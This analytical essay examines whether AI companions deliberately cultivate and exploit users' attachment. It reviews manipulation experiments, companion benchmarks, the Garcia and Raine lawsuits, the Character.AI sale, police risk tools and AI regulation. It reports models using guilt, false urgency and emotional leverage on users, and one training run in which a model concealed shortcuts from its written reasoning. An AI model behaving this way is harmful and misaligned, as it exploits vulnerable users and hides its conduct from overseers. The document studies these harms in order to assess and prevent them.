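In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to the model, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy.

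In about half of those conversations, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative cues, which are recognisable tactics that bypass a person's reasoning, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. In the other half, they gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

An AI judge then checked the policy conversations for eight kinds of cue. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only the goal. So an operator can get some manipulation without asking for it, and a rule in the operator's instructions against deception does not prove that the companion was honest.

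Suppose an investigator finds a cue in one reply and wants to know whether someone told the model to use such cues. On these figures, the cue is about 3.4 times as likely if someone did (30.3 ÷ 8.8), so finding it multiplies the odds of such an instruction by 3.4. If the investigator started with a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, the odds become 3.4 to 99, a probability of about 3.4%.

Replies without cues also affect the estimate. Each is only 0.76 times as likely under the explicit instruction (69.7 ÷ 91.2), so it lowers the probability. Five cues alone would multiply the odds by about 484 and raise the probability from 1% to 83%. If they came from a conversation with 20 replies, the other 15 would bring the probability back down to about 8%.

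Even 8% is unreliable, because this calculation treats the replies as independent. Replies in one conversation share a user, a topic and often a character. A user who keeps threatening to leave may get an appeal to guilt every time, and a judge that misreads a running joke once will probably misread it again. If the first reply determined all the others, 20 replies would provide no more evidence than one. To combine the replies properly, the investigator would need to know how cues cluster within conversations under each kind of instruction.

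The model also had a hidden goal in both groups, so the ratio of 3.4 doesn't compare instructed manipulation with ordinary conversation. Akbulut and colleagues measured cues only in the policy discussions and left companionship and romance to future research. An AI companion playing a jealous lover might appeal to guilt very often even without an instruction to manipulate, which would bring the ratio close to 1.

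An investigator also can't infer deliberate design from whether the manipulation succeeded. In the policy discussions, the researchers detected no difference in persuasiveness between the model instructed to use cues and the one given only the goal. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour, while speaking ill of other people was associated with more change in beliefs. These are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt mainly when someone was already resisting.

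### Turning the warmth up and down

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) identified a pattern in a model's internal activity associated with seeking a relationship with the user, then strengthened or weakened it. In randomised trials with 3,532 participants, they compared people who talked to more and less relationship-seeking versions of the model, and followed some participants for a month.

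People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions at first. Their enjoyment then declined, but their signs of attachment grew and they became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the result cannot be explained by lonelier people choosing warmer companions. This is good evidence that a developer can cause attachment by changing a setting.

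Moderately relationship-seeking versions were the most appealing and produced the most attachment, so a company that tuned its product for attachment might end up with a fairly restrained companion. A log showing the clingiest companion does not necessarily come from the company that tried hardest to create attachment.

Instructions can have a similar effect, depending on the model. For 4,000 of their simulated conversations, Yue and colleagues gave two models new standing instructions, either to respect the user's autonomy or to pursue an outcome, such as prolonging the conversation or making the user more dependent. DeepSeek-V3.2's score for fostering dependency, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell by 1.41 under the protective instructions and rose by 0.70 under the outcome-seeking ones. Emotional blackmail changed in the same directions. With GPT-5.4, neither set of instructions made much difference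 to how well the simulated user resisted.

An investigator who has an operator's instructions should therefore test them on the model that sent the messages. DeepSeek's results also suggest that an operator could get much of this behaviour by leaving out the protective instructions, which looks more like neglect than design. But the conversations were short, and one version of GPT-4o played the user while another did the scoring.

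*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models from four developers. Claude Sonnet 4 played a user who grew more attached to the model, more dependent on it or more convinced that it was a person. In matched control conversations, the user did none of this. Each conversation ran for up to 12 exchanges, and AI judges scored every reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the bond). Grok 4.1 Fast told one user, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments."

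Models from the same developer behaved alike. OpenAI's two models averaged 0.39 and 0.40, and Google's two averaged 0.80 and 0.82. The lowest average was 0.14, for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and the highest was 0.99, for an older Grok model. Size did not explain the pattern, so Singh and colleagues suggest that the developers' later training choices did. If every model had behaved the same way, imitation of human writing would have been enough to explain it. The differences suggest that something each developer did affected its models' behavior, but not necessarily that any developer was trying to make users attached.

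The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than their scores. A second AI judge ranked them almost identically, but it disagreed with the first on 10 of the 24 planned comparisons, and the ratio between the highest and lowest scores fell from 7 to 2.4. The simulated user also led every escalation, even when the model resisted, so the test is better at showing whether a model will go along with a bond the user initiates than whether it will initiate one itself.

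### Replaying Mara's conversation

These experiments concern models in general, but an investigator can replay a conversation to find out why one companion sent a particular message. In the second invented log, Mara tried to cancel her subscription, and Robin reminded her that her mother had packed while she was at school. The investigator would restore the conversation to just before Robin's reply and have the model respond, say, 200 times, because its replies vary from run to run. Then they would change one thing and generate another 200 replies.

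| What the investigator changes | If the cruel reply becomes much rarer | If it stays as common |
|---|---|---|
| Mara's account shows that she has already renewed | Robin was probably pursuing the renewal | It looks more like a habit |
| The operator's instruction to offer a yearly plan is gone | The operator's instruction helped to cause it | The cause is probably elsewhere |
| A plain description replaces Robin's character | The character's author contributed | The character matters little |
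| Another developer's model runs with the same instructions | The first developer's training contributed | The instructions may be enough, or many models do this |

The renewal test checks for functional intention by removing the renewal Robin would be trying to secure. If Robin mentioned the packing in 120 of 200 original runs but only 10 of 200 after the renewal, it would be hard to call the message a habit. The investigator should still try several wordings.

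The other tests help identify who was responsible, but an instruction can cause a cruel message that nobody wanted. "Offer the yearly plan to anyone who cancels" is ordinary salesmanship, and whoever wrote it may never have imagined that Robin would bring up Mara's mother. Failing to foresee this would be a much weaker excuse after the first few complaints.

Replays need the exact model version, the operator's instructions at the time, whatever Robin had stored about Mara, and the settings that control how much Robin's replies vary. Mara has none of these. A replay on a newer version might test a different system, especially if the company has changed Robin's behaviour since she complained.

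### The model's reasoning and activations

Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, often where users cannot see it. If Robin had written "She's about to cancel, so mention her mother", that would be far stronger evidence than the message alone, which might just be a clumsy attempt at closeness. It would still not be conclusive, because Robin could have been planning a scene for its character, or the written reasoning may not have caused the reply.

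Innocent-looking reasoning is even weaker evidence, because training can teach a model to leave things out. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

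Suppose engineers at a well-intentioned companion company notice their model reasoning about how to make users feel guilty, and they train it until such reasoning disappears. The guilt-inducing messages might continue, and a later investigator would find nothing suspicious in the model's reasoning. The investigator therefore needs to know whether the developer ever rewarded or penalised that reasoning.

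Activations are the numbers a model computes between reading the conversation and producing the next word. They are harder to interpret than written reasoning, but a model cannot produce a reply without them. Researchers look for patterns that go with an idea, such as "this user is lonely", then strengthen or weaken them to see whether the replies change, much as Kirk and colleagues did. If weakening Robin's representation of "the user may leave" stopped the appeals to guilt, that would be good evidence that the prospect of the user leaving had produced them.

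Finding only a representation of loneliness in the model would prove much less, because a companion that comforts people well also needs to recognise loneliness. Researchers also choose the labels for these patterns and sometimes get them wrong.

Activations could even count against deliberate design by the developer. Singh and colleagues cite research by Lu and others on a pattern of activations that corresponds to a model's usual assistant persona. Some conversations, including those with emotionally vulnerable users, moved models away from that persona. If a companion's devotion comes from this kind of drift, its developer may not have trained for it, though a developer that knew about the drift and did nothing would be more at fault.

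### What a company's records could show

The operator's standing instructions, or system prompt, are the simplest record to interpret. An instruction such as "If the user says goodbye, make them feel guilty" would settle what the operator wanted. Most prompts are probably vaguer. "You are devoted to the user and miss them when they are away" is consistent with deliberate cultivation, but also with a romance app whose customers know what they are paying for. Earlier drafts of the prompt would help. For example, it would be suspicious if someone had deleted "accept goodbyes gracefully" a week after subscriptions fell.

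Training records show what the developer rewarded. Meta rewarded engagement, but people can engage with a product without becoming attached to it. A reward based on how much users said they would miss the companion would be more direct evidence.

Product experiments could provide even stronger evidence. Suppose a company gives half its users a plain farewell and half a needy one. The needy version brings 5% more people back the next day and doubles the complaints about guilt, and a manager makes it the default. The manager had an alternative, could see the needy message's effects, and chose that message because the company gained. It wouldn't matter if the model had originally picked up the line from romance novels. Like the man who learned that crying made his partner stay, the company learned that the tactic worked, but it also kept a written record of what it noticed.

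Internal warnings usually show knowledge rather than purpose. If an engineer reports that some users are skipping sleep to talk to their AI companions, and the manager does nothing, the manager may have been reckless without wanting anyone to lose sleep. A Scottish court could convict someone of domestic abuse on the basis of recklessness, but the thesis of weaponised attachment requires evidence of purpose.

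Records can also clear a company, for example by showing that it removed clingy goodbye messages from its chatbot even though engagement fell. Investigators have to read the records as a whole, as they would a couple's messages in a coercive control case, because one junior employee's joke about getting users "hooked" is no better as evidence than a single selected screenshot.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

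Outsiders seldom see a company's internal records unless a court orders the company to produce them. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had become romantically attached to a chatbot on Character.AI.

Garcia alleged that the founders had intentionally designed a deceptive, sexualised product and knowingly marketed it to children. The public evidence was mostly the conversations of Sewell, a vulnerable boy. In the last of them, the chatbot, playing a character from *Game of Thrones*, urged him to come home to her. That message is weak evidence of what anyone at the company intended, since the fictional character might say the same to an absent lover.

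In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. At that stage a judge must assume the allegations are true, so the ruling was not a finding about design. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the company settled several such lawsuits early in 2026. Garcia's was among them, so no jury decided whether the company had set out to make children attached.

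In a court filing of October 2026, state governments alleged that the company had marketed Character.AI as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). If the states are right, the company knew about a danger, but that would not show that it wanted users to become attached or planned to exploit them.

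### Raine v. OpenAI

The allegation against OpenAI is closer to the thesis of weaponised attachment. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in August 2025, after the death of their son Adam, whose conversations with ChatGPT are discussed earlier. They alleged that GPT-4o had features "intentionally designed to foster psychological dependency".

The Raines' case relies on more than the transcript. They alleged that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. If so, the company's software had detected the danger, though an automatic flag does not mean that anyone had read the messages. In an amended complaint, they also cited OpenAI's published rules for its models, alleging that the company had replaced an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm with guidance to keep the user talking.

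A dated change to one of OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT is much better evidence of a decision than anything ChatGPT wrote. But the change has an innocent explanation, because a good human listener would also stay with a suicidal person and urge them to get help. Internal discussion of why OpenAI changed the rule could show whether it meant to support these users or to cultivate attachment.

OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that the quoted messages needed more context. It filed fuller transcripts with the court under seal. Both sides therefore relied on the same log, only part of which the public could read.

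The Raines' allegations about design had not gone to trial at that point, and OpenAI has faced many more lawsuits since. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states sued the company on 14 October 2026. The states share lawyers, and their complaints contain large identical passages, so they do not represent eight independent investigations.

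### Who holds Character.AI's logs?

Investigators can't replay a conversation or compare it with a company's records unless someone has kept both. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and put its assets up for sale, including the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts.

Forty attorneys general, from 39 states and the District of Columbia, asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale of Character.ai (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). They set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its users' data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of the nine in the draft contract the company filed on 5 November.

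On 23 November, 42 attorneys general objected to the proposed sale. *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026) gives their reasons. Under the terms proposed at the time, the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or delete a user's data on request, and could resell the data. The attorneys general also complained that bidders had received information about the company's safety failures that the court had not.

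According to the Illinois release, the company linked each chat to the user's profile, internet address and other data, and gave risk scores to users it had flagged. Those scores could be important evidence, because the company could hardly argue that it had no warning if a companion kept pressing a user to stay after the company had marked that user as at risk. But someone would still have to show what the scores measured and who looked at them.

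Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) cites North Carolina's attorney general as saying that the court has ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data. On 2 December, Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a new company backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, had won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims.

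Character.AI says that Smirks and Pangs will keep the platform running and users will keep their chat histories, so this is not a sale to a data buyer. It also says that no accounts or data of users under 18 will transfer. The court has not yet approved the sale. It has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

If the court approves these terms, Smirks and Pangs will hold both the adult users' logs and the AI models, the two main things needed for a replay. The announcement does not mention training records, product experiments or internal messages. It also does not specify who will keep the children's logs, which matter most for claims like Garcia's.

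A user who has the company delete an intimate conversation is safer from the next buyer, but may also destroy the best record of how the companion treated them. The court could ease this conflict between privacy and evidence by letting users download their logs before deleting them, and by ordering someone independent to keep the old models and instructions under seal. Otherwise, a real user in Mara's position could show an investigator what her companion wrote to her, but not the instructions it was following or the risk score the company had given her.

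## Should risk assessments use the coercive control framing?

A regulator or company assessing whether an AI companion is safe can seldom wait for a court to release internal records, so it has to rely on what it can test, read and ask for. Research on coercive control can help it decide what to look for, such as conduct that builds up over months and pressure that relies on the user's attachment. But an assessor who acted only on proof of intent would leave a lot of harm unaddressed, because companions can hurt people in ways nobody planned.

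### Reading the whole course of conduct

Robin's messages to Mara look much less serious if an assessor scores each one separately. Under the coercive control framing, the assessor connects the plea on day 40 to what Mara confided on day 3.

Police research gives this approach some support. Myhill and Hohl (2016), in *The ‘golden thread’*, took a random sample of 600 domestic incidents reported to an English police force and examined which of the victims' answers to a standard questionnaire tended to occur together. Threats, controlling behaviour, sexual coercion, isolation and fear were most typical of the overall pattern. Choking and the use of weapons also fitted the pattern, but injury in the latest incident did not do so consistently. An officer who looks mainly for injuries could therefore miss much of the abuse. However, the study only shows which answers cluster in cases that reach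 the police, so it can't tell us which victims will be harmed next.

The coercive control framing also shifts the burden of explanation from the user to the people responsible for the companion. Assessors who start with the user look at how lonely the user is, how many hours they spend in the app and whether they have friends, so the obvious remedy is to advise the user to take breaks. Under the coercive control framing, assessors examine what the companion did to keep the user there, who trained or instructed it, and who was paid. They treat the user's attachment as an ordinary response to something designed to be lovable, and the remedy is to change the product.

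An operator still needs to know when a user is in danger, and it can ask about vulnerability without blaming anyone. But it still has to provide safeguards, even if it knows which users are vulnerable.

### Fear, gender and wanted relationships

Coercive control is a theory about people, mostly men, who dominate their partners. Myhill and Hohl call it "highly gendered" and follow Stark in holding that much of it works through inequality between the sexes. A man who tells his wife what to wear and how to keep house is relying on expectations that other people share. Robin has no such expectations to rely on, and Mara has no reason to be physically afraid of it. If officials used the same term for clingy chatbots, police and the public might come to see coercive control as an emotional annoyance, which would harm women whose partners track their phones.

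This objection is convincing about the name. An assessor can read messages as a series, and record cultivation and exploitation, without using the term "coercive control". It would be reasonable to reserve that term for cases where a person controls someone, including a man who uses an AI companion to monitor or threaten his partner. The gendered analysis is still useful for some products. An app that sells an endlessly obedient girlfriend may influence what its users believe about women, which is a separate risk from harm to the users themselves.

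Another objection is that the framing treats wanted relationships as abuse. Many people knowingly choose an affectionate AI companion and feel better for having it. Telling them that an abuser is controlling them would be insulting, and usually wrong. It would also assume that an attached person can't judge their own life, which is the mistake Lesiak and Gelsthorpe complained of.

The four conditions set out earlier protect most of these users, because they apply only when a user is pressured to give up something they were reluctant to give. Users who welcome the pressure itself are harder to assess. Someone who likes being begged to stay may be enjoying a story or may have stopped noticing the harm it does, and an assessor should ask them before deciding.

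### What DASH has achieved

It would help to look at how well risk assessment has worked for domestic abuse before building a similar checklist for AI companions. Most UK police forces adopted DASH (Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Honour Based Violence) in 2009. An officer asks the victim 27 questions about topics including injuries, fear, isolation, jealousy and money, then grades the risk of serious harm as standard, medium or high. Fourteen or more "yes" answers usually mean high risk, but the officer can overrule the score. High-risk cases go to a meeting of local agencies, which plan how to protect the victim.

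*Dashing Hopes?* (Turner, Medina and Brown, 2019) compared officers' risk grades with later recorded crime in 41,570 cases of partner abuse from one large urban police force. In about 5.6% of cases, the victim suffered another recorded crime within a year that was at least as serious as an assault with injury. Officers had graded only 5.7% of these victims as high risk and 67% as standard risk.

The officers' grades would rank a victim who was later seriously harmed above one who wasn't, for risk, about 54% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. The best statistical model using the same answers reached about 60%.

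Good protection could make accurate grades look wrong, because a victim graded as high risk whom the agencies kept safe counts as a false alarm. Turner and colleagues found that this could explain little of the result. Officers had graded so few cases as high risk that, even if protection had worked every time, they would still have missed most of the victims who came to harm.

Some criticism of DASH is weaker than it sounds. The Week's *Dash* cites a 2020 London School of Economics (LSE) study in which nearly nine in ten victims of repeat violence had been graded standard or medium risk. But officers in the force Turner and colleagues studied gave those grades to 96% of all partner-abuse cases, so we can't tell from the LSE figure alone whether grading helped.

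The most favourable recent evidence comes from Dyfed-Powys Police in Wales, which had trained its officers, given them live access to background information and had supervisors check each grade. Caulfield, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *The Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour-Based Violence (DASH) Risk Assessment*, looked back at the DASH grades of three groups of offenders:

| Group | Offenders with a DASH grade | Graded high risk |
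|---|---|---|
| Later committed a deadly or potentially deadly offence | 62 | 25.8% |
| Had five or more domestic abuse incidents | 427 | 16.2% |
| Had one incident and no more | 432 | 5.3% |

The grades separated the deadly group from the one-time offenders with a score of 0.67, compared with 0.54 for the other force's officers on the same scale. A shortened form, without the questions that had not helped, scored 0.80. Part of the improvement may come from better training, and part may come from an easier comparison, since it is easier to tell the worst offenders from people who never came to police attention again than to rank an ordinary caseload. The shortened form also needs testing on new cases, because dropping the questions that failed in one set of data inflates the score on that data. Even in this force, officers had graded only about a quarter of the deadly cases as high risk.

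### Control is harder to record than injury

These results seem awkward for anyone who wants to assess coercive control. Turner and colleagues' best model for partner abuse left out the question about control and jealousy. In that model, constant calls, texts or following were associated with slightly *lower* risk after adjusting for the other answers.

However, the model was predicting recorded violent and sexual crimes. A woman whose partner isolated her for a year without a reported assault would count as having suffered no serious harm. Turner and colleagues warn about this. An assessment of companion apps could make the same mistake by counting only suicides and hospital visits, when most of the harm might be lost sleep, money and friends.

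The answers about control are also less reliable. Myhill, Hohl and Johnson (2023), in *The ‘officer effect’ in risk assessment for domestic abuse*, found that victims' answers depended partly on which officer asked. The effect was strongest for questions about controlling and coercive behaviour and weakest for physical injuries. Caulfield and colleagues cite fieldwork in which one officer had copied and pasted answers from a previous assessment. Analysing conversation logs doesn't require an interviewer, but the results still depend on who labels the logs.

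Sources also disagree about what DASH is for. Richards (2009), in *Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour Based Violence (DASH, 2009)*, warns that risk assessment "is not a predictive process". Myhill and Hohl would rather use it to find the sources of danger and match them to help. That aim is sensible, but a police force that protects only the victims it rates as high-risk is still relying on a prediction. Caulfield and colleagues also cite a later study in which a model using existing police records scored about 0.75. Adding the DASH answers did not improve the model, so the history built up over time was more informative than one interview.

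### DASH's replacement

In 2022, the College of Policing, which sets standards for police in England and Wales, replaced frontline officers' earlier risk assessment with the Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment (DARA), which focuses more on controlling behaviour. The College's *Police better equipped to spot controlling behaviour* (2022) reports that a pilot raised the proportion of officers who reached the same decision as a domestic abuse expert by 38%. This is encouraging, but it does not show that DARA prevents harm. *Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools* (2025), a statement from the National Police Chiefs' Council, says that DARA's open questions are better at revealing what is happening, particularly in higher-risk cases of coercive control.

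The changeover from DASH to DARA is incomplete. The Home Office's *Post-legislative scrutiny of the Domestic Abuse Act 2021* (2026) describes DARA as the main tool of first-response officers. But Birmingham City University's *Expert warns DASH questionnaire only offers ‘snapshot’ of risks for domestic abuse* reports a BBC finding that more than half of forces still used DASH. Both could be true, since some forces use DARA at the scene and DASH for a second assessment. SafeLives, the charity that helped to develop DASH, asks the government in *Risk pathways and our position on DASH* (2025) to update the tool and not to scrap it without a tested alternative. It points out that DARA does not cover some forms of abuse, such as honour-based abuse. The UK government has promised to review police risk assessments and to update its guidance on coercive control by the end of 2026.

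These problems are a reason not to give each companion user a risk score and help only those with the highest scores. Police have to guess which victims need protection first because they can't directly change how a violent man behaves. But an operator can remove guilt-inducing goodbyes from the companion for every user at once, without predicting whom they would have hurt.

### Should rules depend on purpose or effect?

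If "weaponised" means deliberate, the framing would excuse unintended harm, because a company could answer any complaint by saying that its model had learned the behaviour from training data such as romance novels. Coercive control laws differ in how much intent they require, as do the newer rules for AI.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

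The Act's preamble states that nobody needs to have intended the significant harm, although the word "purposefully" seems to require intention. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 also extend the ban to systems that learn manipulative techniques without anyone having planned it. In Mara's case, the bigger obstacle would probably be showing that the harm was significant. Robin pushed her into a yearly plan she couldn't afford, and a regulator might not consider that enough. Article 5 separately bans exploiting people's vulnerability because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation, but loneliness does not obviously fit any of these.

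California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, mostly avoids the question of purpose by giving operators specific duties. They must tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue. An earlier draft would have required operators to act against rewards that arrive at unpredictable intervals, the mechanism in traumatic bonding, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

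Washington State's House Bill 2225, passed in 2026, comes much closer to the pattern in Mara's log. For minors, it restricts "manipulative engagement techniques", including:

- simulated distress when the user wants to leave
- encouragement to withdraw from family and friends
- requests for purchases that the companion presents as necessary to keep the relationship

It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is not yet in force, and these restrictions would not protect an adult like Mara.

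A rule about conduct is the easiest to enforce, because a reader can see from the log whether the companion pleaded with a child who was trying to leave, but a system may develop a tactic the rule doesn't list. A rule about effects covers new tactics, but somebody has to show that the companion caused the harm, and lonely people may do badly for other reasons. Purpose is the hardest to prove, because the proof usually depends on company records.

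A risk assessment should therefore base its recommended changes on conduct and likely effect, and use purpose to decide how much blame or punishment is appropriate. A company would then have to stop its companion from being cruel even if it never intended the cruelty, so the excuse about romance novels would no longer work. It deserves a heavier penalty if it tested the cruelty and kept it.

### What developers test for

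Large developers already assess some of this, but mostly as separate problems. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it monitors. The addition covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. A companion that talks one woman into a subscription would fall far below that threshold, although DeepMind's researchers have also studied appeals to guilt and false urgency in ordinary conversations.

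In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the catastrophic risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks, leaving it to usage rules and other policies. It then began to treat emotional reliance as a separate safety problem. In October 2025, it estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it reported that month. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models, and later system cards, the reports that accompany a release, include a score for it.

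OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 97% of the time on a set of difficult conversations about reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. That is a large improvement by OpenAI's own definition of a good reply, but it doesn't show whether users became less dependent, which would require following them over time.

Anthropic's system cards from 2025 describe automated audits in which one model plays the user in many simulated conversations and another checks the replies for behaviour such as flattery, deception and encouraging delusions. These audits can find problems that nobody thought to include in a fixed test. But a simulated user has no real attachment to lose, and in a single conversation the model can't exploit what a user confided in earlier ones.

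These tests would be more useful for companion apps if developers added long histories. A tester could give a model six months of invented conversation, including a painful secret the user shared, then have the user cancel, refuse a purchase or mention a new friend. Comparing scores for the model's responses with and without the history would show whether it treats an attached user worse than a stranger. The operator would need to repeat the test with its own instructions and characters, since the developer may never have seen them.

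### Dark patterns, harmful traits and intimacy capitalism

Other frameworks cover much of the same conduct without comparing anyone to an abuser. Dark patterns are deceptive or manipulative design choices, such as a cancel button that is nearly impossible to find. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, reviewed existing lists of them for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit organisation, and identified 37 that could apply to chatbots. They sorted these into five groups:

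- exploiting users' data and the chatbot's memory
- misleading users about what the chatbot is or can do
- keeping users engaged at the expense of their autonomy
- creating a false social or emotional connection
- pressuring users to spend money

Joshi and colleagues count dark patterns whether or not anyone intended them, which avoids the largest problem with the coercive control framing. They recommend that companies make role play and simulated emotion opt-in, provide natural breaks in conversation, and avoid using attachment to sell things. Opting in is a good answer to the worry about wanted relationships, because people who want affection can still ask for it.

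An assessor working from a list may tick off its items one at a time and miss how they connect. They might count Robin's question on day 3 as data collection and its plea on day 40 as pressured selling. Joshi and colleagues recognise the connection, warning that companies can exploit emotional attachment for data, engagement or money. But the assessor has to look for that sequence deliberately, and the research on abuse helps them do so. Many of the 37 patterns also come from studies of websites and games, and Joshi and colleagues discuss their effects on chatbot users largely as possibilities.

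Knox and colleagues start with harmful traits of AI companions and map what might cause each trait and what harm it might do. Because they compare each companion with a more responsibly designed one, a company can't defend a manipulative companion merely by showing that its users would be lonelier without it.

Their maps also include harms with no exploiter. One Replika user realised that his companion's existence seemed to depend on him, and worried that she would curl up in a corner of her virtual space forever once he was gone. He did not want to stop talking to her, and his post describes no pressure to stay. Knox and colleagues trace such distress partly to the fact that these relationships have no natural end. They suggest borrowing a happy ending from the Tamagotchi, a 1990s digital pet. Some Tamagotchis died of neglect, which upset children, but others grew up, found a partner and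 left happily. An assessor looking only for coercion would be unlikely to think of that remedy. The maps can help an assessor choose what to test, but they do not prove harm.

"Intimacy capitalism" is a broader label for businesses that make money from closeness. It draws attention to how they charge. An operator that charges per message earns more from every extra hour of use, while one that charges a flat fee pays for the extra computing and gains only if the user renews. Such incentives can explain why several companies' products behave alike even if no manager planned it. The label is less helpful for judging a particular app, because therapists and dating sites also earn money from intimacy. An assessor who knows the operator's motive still needs to find out what the companion did and whom it hurt.

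These approaches work well together. The list of dark patterns helps an assessor recognise conduct, the causal maps help identify effects and remedies, and the business model shows who benefits. Under the coercive control framing, the assessor also considers the order of events and whether someone used the bond as leverage.

### A worked assessment

Hearth is a hypothetical companion app for adults. It costs £12 a month, runs on a model rented from a large developer, and lets each user choose a character. An assessor has test accounts, logs donated by 400 users, permission to replay conversations, and some of the company's records. The assessor makes separate findings on conduct, effect, benefit and evidence of purpose.

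| Finding | Conduct | Effect | Who benefits | Evidence of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needy goodbyes | 58 of 200 test goodbyes met with guilt or a teaser | Complaints about guilt doubled in a trial with random assignment | Hearth, which kept 4% more subscribers in the trial | Strong: a manager saw both results and made the needy version the default |
| Confidences used at cancellation | In 9 of 150 real cancellations, the companion brought up a private loss | 5 of the 9 users stayed; 2 said they felt trapped | Hearth, by at least £12 for each user who stayed | None found: replays gave the same reply just as often when the user had already renewed |
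| Evening messages saying "I missed you" | Sent only to users who had switched them on | Users said they felt less lonely; a trial found no loss of time with friends | Both sides | Hearth wanted renewals, and users wanted the messages |
| Replacement of the old model | Personalities changed overnight without notice | 31 users described grief | Hearth, through lower running costs | To save money; no sign that anyone wanted distress |

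The evidence of purpose is strongest for the needy goodbyes, and Hearth is responsible for them whatever the developer's model had learned. But they may not depend on attachment. When the assessor repeated the test on accounts loaded with six months of friendly conversation, 62 of 200 goodbyes met with pressure to stay, hardly more than the 58 on new accounts. Hearth deliberately pressured its users to stay, but the evidence doesn't show that it first built a bond for that purpose.

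The cancellation replies are the reverse. In them, the model uses what users confided as leverage, just as Robin did, and the users lose money they had decided not to spend. Yet nobody at Hearth seems to have planned these replies, and the replays suggest the model was not pursuing the renewal either. The most likely cause is an instruction to "bring up things the user cares about", because the replies nearly disappeared when the assessor removed it.

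An assessor who required both a cultivated bond and a proven purpose would therefore clear Hearth on both findings, which would be a bad result for the users who felt trapped. An assessor who judged conduct and effect would find that both problems need fixing immediately. Hearth should restore the plain goodbye and stop its companions from mentioning private losses when someone cancels. The current goodbyes also justify a penalty, because the manager knew their effect and chose them to make money.

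Hearth can keep the evening messages, with an easy way to turn them off. Before it next changes the model, it should give users notice, a chance to save their conversations and, if possible, a period when they can still talk to the old version. No one exploited these users, but Hearth could have spared them some grief by being more considerate.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because nine cancellations are too few for a reliable rate and the people who donated logs may differ from those who didn't. The assessor should ask Hearth for every cancellation in the past year and check again three months after the changes. If Hearth has read the complaints by then but still uses the same cancellation replies, the assessor should record that the company knew. If an email shows that Hearth kept the replies because they saved subscriptions, the assessor should change the entry under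 purpose from "none found" to "strong".
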